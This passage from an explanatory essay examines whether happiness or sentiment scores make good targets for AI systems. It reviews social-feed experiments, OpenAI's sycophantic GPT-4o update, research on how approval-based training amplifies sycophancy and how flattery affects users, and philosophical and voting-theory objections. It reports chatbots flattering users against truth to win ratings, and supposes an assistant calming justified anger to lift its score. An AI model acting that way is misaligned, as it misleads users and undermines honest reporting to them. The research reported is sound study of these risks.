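Users' experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of good and bad experiences on the platform. Two of the algorithms, Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064), caused most of this decline. Add News also had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, a reduction of 0.044. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that experience may have worsened because seeing more news about the other side is "kind of a downer", or because the team had not refined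 its algorithms through user testing.

An AI system choosing among the five alternative feeds by users' reported experience would have had a reason to reject Add News, but the well-being results gave no clear reason to prefer any of the five to the platforms' ordinary feeds. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic was the feed that reduced both outrage and polarisation without a significant decline in reported experience, so reducing them doesn't always make users' experience worse. In Brady's experiment, people whose feed limited extreme users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than people on the engagement-based feed did. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, that feed mainly reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement ranking overamplifies, without selecting for balanced politics or removing controversial subjects.

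Correcting one distortion can introduce another. In the simulated-feed studies, an algorithm that favoured content with appeal across political groups reduced moral and emotional posts, but participants then underestimated how common some of those posts really were. A council that used such a feed to reduce conflict might leave residents unaware of how angry their neighbours were about bus services.

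Stray and colleagues expect that a platform that adopted these algorithms would see larger effects than they found. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Less polarised users might also share less polarising material with their friends. Publishers and politicians would have a reason to write differently, as they apparently did after Facebook's change in 2018. This argument is reasonable, but the same incentive might lead publishers and politicians to imitate the features that the classifiers reward. For example, a party could present its attacks as compassionate personal stories.

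### From feeds to a score for a whole population

The objections to engagement metrics don't automatically apply to sentiment scores. A reply to a post can express delight or disgust, but a survey answer can state which one the person felt. People also keep using services that don't make them happier. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election in which people who deactivated Facebook reported higher well-being, though they knew less about politics. An engagement score would have counted their departure as a loss, while a well-being survey would have counted it as a gain if it still included them after they left.

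Some of Facebook's problems could occur with any target, however. Political parties and publishers changed their behaviour because the attention they got depended on a metric, and they would have had the same incentive if the metric had been based on surveys of mood. Correcting a metric while using it to judge the corrections would also be difficult with survey data.

Each user also gets their own feed, whereas the city's residents have to share a bus network. Evidence that a satisfaction-based feed pleases its readers is therefore relevant to how the assistant should word a message, but is of little use in judging whether a single score should decide what the council does. A harmful feed can also lose users to a rival platform, while residents who dislike the city's choices would have to move away.

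Experiments that deliberately reordered people's feeds for weeks or months usually shifted attitudes by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less. These small effects are reassuring about manipulation, but the experiments used ranking rules fixed in advance, whereas a system with a sentiment target would keep using whatever worked on each person.

Small effects are also hard to detect, even with a good measure. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, researchers need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations at the usual threshold for significance. They can reduce that number by comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones, as Stray and colleagues did. A platform with billions of users can find enough people. The city surveys a thousand residents a week, so it would need about eight months to test one change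 to its notices with an effect that small, using a simple comparison. With one week of responses, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the shifts in political opinion that Gauthier and colleagues found on X. The assistant would probably fall back on its plentiful chat logs and smiley faces, which resemble the clicks and reactions that misled Facebook.

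## Evidence from chatbots trained on user approval

Unlike a feed, which ranks what other people have posted, a chatbot writes each reply for the person who will rate it. If users reward agreement, it can agree with all of them, even when they hold opposite views. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests.

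### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Within two days, staff saw that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

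OpenAI trains its chatbots on several rewards at once, which measure, for example, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A reward can lose influence without changing, because its effect depends on its share of the total. Suppose a resident shows the city's assistant a furious letter she is about to send to the council. In this invented example, an honest warning that the insults will hurt her case earns 1.0 from the primary reward and 0.2 from the thumbs reward, while praise for the letter earns 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward makes up 30% of the total, the warning scores higher, 0.76 to 0.69. At 40%, the praise scores higher, 0.72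 to 0.68, even though the warning still earns more from the primary reward.

OpenAI is cautious about what caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" when combined. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had put more of the blame on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* goes further and concludes that the system learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

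The update had passed OpenAI's checks before release. Automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The company released the update based on the users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

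The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same signal. It counted thumbs-ups, users' choices between two replies, and patterns of use. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model that flatters them will do well on all three. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged corrections to its "meaningful social interactions" metric by their effect on that same metric.

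OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release, based on testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. This lets people overrule the A/B results, but to do so they will have to block a product that users appear to like, for reasons they can't quantify.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a chatbot agree more often with a user's false belief. Like the Borda theorem, their analysis describes an ideal case. Let *p* be the share of replies that agree with the mistake before training, and let β again be the strength of the training. Let *m*₁ be the average of *e*^(β*r*) over the agreeing replies, where *r* is a reply's reward, and let *m*₀ be the same average over the replies that correct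 the user. After training, the share that agree is

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. Suppose a resident wrongly insists that the number 14 still runs on Sundays, and the assistant agrees 20% of the time before training. If agreeing replies always score 1 point higher than corrections, agreement rises to 40% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. If corrections score 1 point higher, it falls to 8% at β = 1. The same training can therefore make a chatbot more honest or more sycophantic, depending on the reward. If the assistant never agreed with the mistake before training, agreement stays at zero under either reward.

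Light training makes a chatbot agree with users more often if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections, and less often if they have a lower one. Harder training can reverse the result if a few agreeing replies score extremely high. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 1% score 6. As the training strength β increases, the share of replies that agree falls from 20% to 15% at β = 0.5, then rises to 32% at β = 1. A developer who checked only after light training would think that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

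The difference in average reward between agreeing replies and corrections comes from the choices of the people who compare them. Suppose *P* is the share of people who choose a particular agreeing reply over a particular correction. If the reward model fits people's choices exactly, agreement gets the higher average reward when the average of log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) over all such pairs is positive. A narrow preference for agreement in most pairs might still not give it the higher average reward. For example, if agreement wins nine comparisons with 55% of the votes and loses the tenth with 5%, the average is −0.11, so corrections get the higher average reward.

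Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person is likely to share the mistake. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT work this way. The researchers didn't test this conjecture.

Researchers tested whether reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so corrections usually scored higher. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy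 rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the first version of the Sunday bus example, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and keeps the share at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement, this correction changes the trained chatbot least. It doesn't remove sycophancy that was there before training. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement, including agreement conveyed only by omission, and the chatbot may learn to exploit that program's errors. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the correction, but in an earlier experiment by other researchers, a similar penalty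 reduced sycophancy.

### How much people's choices favour agreement

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so a count of agreeable replies can exaggerate the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge both how agreeable a reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of human judges about 92% of the time. They applied it to three collections of human choices between chatbot replies:

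| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Overall, people only weakly preferred agreement, often where it was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while those in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this difference partly reflects whom the researchers asked and what they asked them to judge. Developers may therefore be able to reduce sycophancy by collecting preferences differently, without giving up human feedback.

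Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then picked 20 values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy and trained small chatbots on the guides for them. On average, these chatbots agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for chatbots trained on guides for the opposite values. Training on randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

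They also found evidence that bears on OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Placing a one-paragraph description of the user before a question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The study used invented users and questions designed to provoke sycophancy, so these figures don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Without the description, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, which suggests that developers can largely avoid the problem, at least on questions like these.

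### What agreement does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one case described by The Decoder, a person asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

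Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones, changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

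| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Willingness to return for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, labelled as human or AI advice | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

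A company that looked only at the last two columns would release the sycophantic chatbot. Participants also trusted it more, and many described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that an AI wrote the advice lowered their opinion of the advice but not its influence on them. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

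The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments, but its results are harder to interpret. Nobody independently judged who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured what participants intended to do, not whether they later made peace. Because the other chatbot disapproved of users' actions, the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism.

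In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. In their longest study, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one in 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

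People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful and felt more understood than people who used the neutral one. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. This result needs to be replicated because the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent with other people, on how well participants felt other people understood them, or on intellectual humility. The three chatbots also didn't differ in their effect on emotional well-being.

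If the city used this chatbot, the verdict would depend on which question the city asked. Ratings collected after each chat would rise, general mood as measured by a survey would probably stay the same, and survey responses about residents' social lives might show a small decline.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being easily understood by a chatbot makes people judge their friends by a higher standard. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough. The researchers tested whether the chatbot had instead turned people against those they were complaining about. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more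 than one with a neutral chatbot did. This result also suggests that criticism from the comparison chatbot may account for some of the effects Cheng and colleagues found.

Another 500 participants had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those participants said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

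### Why developers still use feedback

User feedback is still useful. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. If 50 residents reject the assistant's answer about Sunday buses, the timetable in its database may be out of date, and an engineer can check. User feedback also helped alert OpenAI to the problem with GPT-4o after its release. In both cases, people interpret the feedback instead of training a model to get better ratings.

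Like the *CharacterFlywheel* developers, OpenAI has since changed how it uses feedback. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reports that the company was also working on better measures of long-term usefulness. The company says it cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came to do, but it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot, so return visits can't show whether a chatbot is helping people or flattering them.

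OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct remedy. The company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training, much as Shapira and colleagues would penalise agreement. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are large improvements, although if similar graders scored both the training and the tests, some of the gain could come from the model learning what the graders miss. OpenAI also still used user preferences to train GPT-5's router, which chose the model that would answer each question. The router was trained partly on which replies users preferred and when they switched models.

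Reducing sycophancy also displeases some users. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and complained again when it became cold. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would let people choose among several default personalities. A choice of personalities would suit users who want criticism, but most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, after trying all three styles, chose the one that agreed with them.

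## Whether a true measure of happiness would be the right target

Suppose the imaginary city has solved every problem with its score, so that it is accurate, includes everybody, compares residents' feelings fairly and is safe from tampering. Whenever the assistant raises the score, residents really are happier. For Layard, who thinks happiness is the only thing that matters for its own sake, that would be enough to justify the target. Others would still object, because they think a city can become happier without becoming better or more fairly governed.

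### Happy in a tank

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick described an imaginary "experience machine". Someone who plugged in would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She wouldn't know that none of it was real. Nozick expected most people to refuse. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which runs roughly as follows:

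1. If only the way a life feels from the inside made it good for the person living it, a blissful life in the machine would be better for her than an ordinary one.
2. Most people judge that it wouldn't be better.
3. The best explanation is that something besides feelings makes a life go well, such as being in touch with reality.
4. A life can therefore feel perfect and still lack something.

Asking about life satisfaction instead of mood doesn't avoid this objection. The woman in the tank would give her life a 10, because she believes she has written the novel. Similarly, residents might be sincerely content because they wrongly believe the council read their objections before it cancelled the number 14.

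Life satisfaction is a better measure than mood for lives that are hard but worthwhile. *Happiness and public choice* (Frey and Stutzer, 2010) gives the example of a single mother with several children, who may care more about her responsibilities than about her emotional well-being. Her mood may be poor, but she could still rate her life highly.

Experiments have cast doubt on the third step. The philosopher Dan Weijers found that 84% of participants refused Nozick's machine, but about a third of those who refused ignored part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others may have preferred the life they already had. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine they were already in a machine and could leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 50% when told they were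 really millionaire artists in Monaco, and 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that a bias toward the status quo may explain why people refuse to plug in.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) replies that the same bias would make De Brigard's students want to stay in the machine. Weijers had tried to remove the bias by asking people to advise a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine. About 55% recommended the machine, but Boris had also enjoyed himself far more in the machine. When Rowland made the two lives equally enjoyable, 73 of 81 participants recommended real life.

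The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland's participants had no option to say the two lives were equally good. But they explained their choices, and only one of the 73 thought it made no difference. If participants had been indifferent, they should also have split about evenly between the two lives. Rowland's result is good evidence that most people value reality as well as pleasure, but not of how much they value it. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that reactions to these scenarios reflect trade-offs, not what is valuable in itself. A happiness score leaves out something most people care about, but many would give it up to escape a miserable life.

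### Contentment with too little

People who live with deprivation may come to want less and feel content. Their contentment doesn't make the deprivation acceptable, so a system that judges their lives by contentment alone will do too little for them.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, compares two accounts of how people's preferences adapt to their circumstances. Jon Elster described a process in which people stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing, because wanting it is painful. He called this "sour grapes", after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people whose circumstances are bad by any reasonable standard. Someone hungry, ill and homeless may still report being happy if she has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies".

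Raising total happiness could penalise people for adapting. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, ask whether courts should award less to accident victims who adapt easily, and whether people who are content with little should pay the taxes of those who would hate to lose income. A system built only to raise the total would have a reason to do both. In the city, it would cut buses where residents resign themselves to the loss fastest. Frey and Stutzer think a society has to settle such questions on grounds other than total happiness.

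How fully people adapt depends on what has happened to them. Frey and Stutzer cite research in which life satisfaction recovered almost fully within two years of a moderate disability, but only partly after a severe one. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012 and found little sign that they got used to being poor. Their poverty would therefore keep showing up in a life satisfaction score. This weakens Sen's objection considerably for people who become poor in a rich country, but less for people who have never known anything better.

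A defender of the score could also correct for adaptation by asking what people would want if they knew more or thought longer. This should work when someone accepts her situation because she doesn't know the alternatives. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that this correction fails when oppressive surroundings have changed a person's values, because her new values may be as well informed as her old ones.

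The philosopher Serene Khader instead defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions bad for her flourishing, and that she wouldn't have formed in better ones. Khader also warns that outsiders can mistake a sensible trade-off for adaptation. A resident who stays in a damp flat to be near her mother may value company more than comfort. To apply Khader's definition, the city would need an idea of a decent life that doesn't come from residents' feelings, so it would no longer be steering by sentiment alone.

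### Anger that leads to reform

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Someone who comes to see her treatment as a violation of her rights may feel angrier and less satisfied before anything improves.

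If reform often depends on such anger, a system that treats all anger as a loss will tend to suppress reform. Suppose a campaign about damp council flats makes tenants angry and lowers the city's score by 0.2 points for two years. The repairs it wins then raise the score by 0.1 points permanently. The gain takes until six years after the campaign began to make up for the loss, so an assistant judged on each year's score would try to calm the tenants.

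Counting the later years too would answer the objection in principle, because the reform eventually raises total happiness. But nobody can reliably predict which protests will succeed, and a system that calmed people whenever success looked unlikely would make success less likely. Some people would also say that the tenants are right to be angry even if they never get their repairs.

Frey and Stutzer make the point about useful discontent only briefly. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, gives a less appealing example. The stigma of unemployment makes people miserable, but it may also keep them looking for work, which helps a country afford generous benefits. Both examples show how unhappiness could be useful, but they don't show how often it is.

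### Misery for a few, comfort for many

A person may sensibly accept an hour of pain at the dentist for years of comfort, because she gets the comfort. In a city, some people may suffer while others benefit. A higher total doesn't compensate those who suffer, so it can't by itself justify harming them. John Rawls made this objection to utilitarianism, known as the separateness of persons, in 1971.

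Suppose all 100,000 residents rate their lives at 6. If the council evicted an unpopular religious group of 100 people from its flats, their ratings would fall to 1 and everyone else's would rise by 0.01. The total would rise, because the group would lose 500 points (100 × 5) while everyone else would gain 999 (99,900 × 0.01).

Some utilitarians and others with similar views would give more weight to people who are worse off. One way to do this is to add up the square roots or logarithms of the ratings, so that a one-point gain raises the total more for someone at 1 than for someone at 6.

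| What the council adds up | Gain to the many | Loss to the 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 999 | 500 | Evict |
| Square roots of ratings | 204 | 145 | Evict |
| Logarithms of ratings | 166 | 179 | Don't evict |
| Logarithms, if the many gain 0.02 each | 332 | 179 | Evict |

Extra weight makes the eviction harder to justify, but under any of these formulas, enough small gains can still outweigh it. Giving absolute priority to the worst-off person would prevent this, but it would also rule out an enormous benefit to everyone else if that person ended up very slightly worse off.

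A different utilitarian reply is that rights themselves promote happiness. If residents knew that the council would evict any group whenever it calculated that doing so would increase total happiness, many would feel less secure. Officials would also sometimes miscalculate. A firm rule against such evictions could therefore produce more happiness in the long run than judging each case separately. This reply relies on a distinction in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* between the standard that makes a decision right and the procedure for making it, so happiness could be the standard even if nobody told the assistant to maximise it.

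This is a strong defence of utilitarianism, but it implies that an unrestricted happiness score would be a bad target. Critics would add that the group's right to stay in its homes shouldn't depend on how safe an eviction makes other people feel.

### Having a say

Frey and Stutzer object that maximising happiness reduces citizens to "metric stations", which supply readings but make no decisions. They argue that people value taking part in decisions as well as getting good results, so government by measurement takes away something people want. They also hold that political action is legitimate only if it ultimately rests on citizens' voluntary agreement, which a measurement of their feelings does not provide.

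Good experimental evidence suggests that people value taking part in decisions. Stutzer cites a study in 49 Indonesian villages, where a researcher randomly assigned whether representatives or a vote of all the villagers would choose development projects. The two methods produced similar projects, but villagers who voted were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to think it fair.

Someone who wants to maximise happiness can accept this result. If people enjoy voting, an accurate score will rise when they vote, so the assistant should recommend more votes. But it would have just as much reason to recommend a sham vote that felt the same. This argument also leaves open whether a decision is legitimate. Residents who lose a fair vote have a reason to accept the outcome because they had a chance to oppose it. A rise in average happiness doesn't give them that reason.

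Frey and Stutzer also doubt that governments would maximise happiness, because politicians want re-election, private benefits and victories for their party's ideology. An AI system built to raise the score might not have those motives, though its operators might. But the system would leave residents with even less to decide.

Frey and Stutzer still want governments to measure happiness. They would publish several indicators, including local ones, so that voters could compare governments and politicians would have to justify their decisions by more than economic growth. Research might show, for example, how compulsory retirement affects people, but the findings would have to hold up in public debate.

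### Adding up preferences instead

Some of these objections apply only to certain kinds of score, which suggests that a better total might avoid them.

| Objection | Mood | Life satisfaction | Any single total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worthwhile life can feel bad | Applies | Mostly avoids it | A broader total can avoid it |
| Contentment can rest on false beliefs | Applies | Applies | Avoidable if the total counts what really happens |
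| People adapt to deprivation | Applies | Applies, though less to poverty | Applies to preferences, less to living conditions |
| Discontent can bring reform | Applies | Applies in the short run | Avoidable in principle by counting later years |
| Many small gains can outweigh ruin for a few | Applies | Applies | Applies unless the worst off get absolute priority |
| People should have a say | Applies | Applies | Applies whenever the total decides |

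The usual alternative in AI research is a total of preferences, which measures how far people get what they want. Someone who wants real friends doesn't get them in Nozick's tank, however happy she feels. Harsanyi, who defended averaging, also proved a theorem that supports adding up preferences. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them, and that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely to happen. Suppose also that the system prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then have this form:

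$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \cdots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Here *Uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility and *wᵢ* is a fixed weight. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, gives theoretical, computational and political reasons for rejecting such a total as a target. The theoretical objection is that people's preferences often don't fit a utility function. A resident may be unable to say whether she would rather keep the bus or the clinic. If she valued them equally, one extra bus a week should decide it, but she may still be unable to choose, and in that case assigning each option a single number can't represent her preferences.

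Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that comparing different people's preferences needs a moral justification, which utility theory alone can't provide. They say this is true even of comparisons most people would agree on, such as that one person's severe illness matters more than another's discomfort in a mask. The objection applies to any single total. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, accept that a complete ranking of outcomes for society is unattainable, but still judge AI systems against it as an ideal. In practice, they would align systems with a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

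The computational objection is that nobody could work out the best plan for everyone. A central planner would have to infer billions of people's preferences, coordinate production and allow for an uncertain future. Even simplified versions of this kind of planning problem can be intractable, and markets can sometimes find solutions with far less computation. This is a serious objection to one AI system running the world economy, but a much weaker one to a city improving its bus timetable, since the new timetable doesn't have to be the best possible.

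Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the political argument that no developer able to build an impartially benevolent system has an incentive to do so. Companies need investors and must obey their own governments. A system powerful enough to plan for everyone would also concentrate power, and its makers' values would probably prevail. These are reasons to distrust anyone who offers to build such a system, but they don't show that the system's goal would be wrong.

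Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming others. Some standards could give certain people a veto. For example, copyright holders could have the right to refuse an AI system that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users might enjoy it.

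People may not agree on the standards either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on standards more easily than on how to weigh everyone's preferences, which is plausible. Where people don't agree, they suggest using standards that people would hypothetically accept. But whoever decides what residents would have accepted has much the same power as whoever sets the weights in a total. Standards could forbid the city's assistant to deceive residents or to recommend evicting an unpopular group. But if the council can afford only the bus or the clinic, residents who agree on all the standards may still disagree about which to keep.

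## Voting rules as an alternative to averaging

Residents who disagree about whether to keep the bus or the clinic can vote on it, but someone has to decide how to count the votes. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Theorists explicitly write down the aggregation rule, state the properties it should have, such as treating all voters alike, and prove which rules have them. Developers who train a reward model also apply an aggregation rule, but they rarely choose it deliberately. In the ideal case, this rule ranks answers by Borda score.

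A majority vote between two options treats all voters and both options equally, and nobody can gain by voting against their own preference, but difficulties arise when there are three or more options.

### What no voting rule can do

Suppose the council can keep only one of three services. One resident ranks them bus, clinic, library. Another ranks them clinic, library, bus, and a third ranks them library, bus, clinic. Two of the three residents prefer the bus to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the library, and two prefer the library to the bus. Whichever service the council keeps, a majority would prefer one of the others to it. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785.

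In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group:

- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
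- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all five conditions. Comparing options in pairs by majority vote can produce a cycle. The Borda score breaks the fourth, which is why dropping the smaller car park (B) from the depot survey put the music venue (A) ahead of the larger car park (C). Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgments, so a council can reasonably decide to give one up.

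Arrow's theorem applies to rankings. Arrow left out how strongly people feel because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Rules that use ratings can escape the theorem. For example, the depot's mean ratings are 5.95 for the venue and 4 for the car park whether or not B is on the list. A sentiment score built from ratings therefore avoids Arrow's problem, if one person's 7 means the same as another's.

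Replacing averaging with a voting rule doesn't prevent strategic voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that if a voting rule doesn't involve chance and can produce three or more outcomes, either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a similar result, now known as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

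The Borda score is easy to manipulate in the depot example. The larger car park wins if everyone votes honestly, but if 36 of the 55 music lovers pretend to prefer the smaller car park to the larger one, the venue wins by 0.55 to 0.545. If all 55 do this and the 45 neighbours respond by ranking the smaller car park first, it wins with 0.725, although every resident prefers the larger one. The theorem shows only that such opportunities exist. Residents need to know roughly how others will vote to exploit them, and some would rather vote honestly.

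### Three other ways to decide about the depot

Drawing lots can resolve a cycle without favouring any option in it. Maximal lotteries, a rule that the American theorist Peter Fishburn developed in 1984, gives each option a probability. The probabilities are set so that, in a head-to-head vote, an option drawn from this lottery would get on average at least as many votes as an option drawn from any other lottery. In the cycle of bus, clinic and library, each gets a probability of one third. An option that beats every other by a majority gets all the probability. The venue beats both car parks by 55 to 45, so the lottery always chooses the venue.

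Nash learning from human feedback applies this rule to chatbots. Developers train a model to predict what share of people would prefer one answer to another. The chatbot then competes against versions of itself and earns more reward when more people would prefer its answer. Training aims for an equilibrium, a mixture of answers that no rival mixture can beat on average. No step gives each answer a single score, so the chatbot can represent a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tested a method of this kind on a simulated population whose preferences among three colours formed a cycle. The language model learned to name each colour about 33% of the time.

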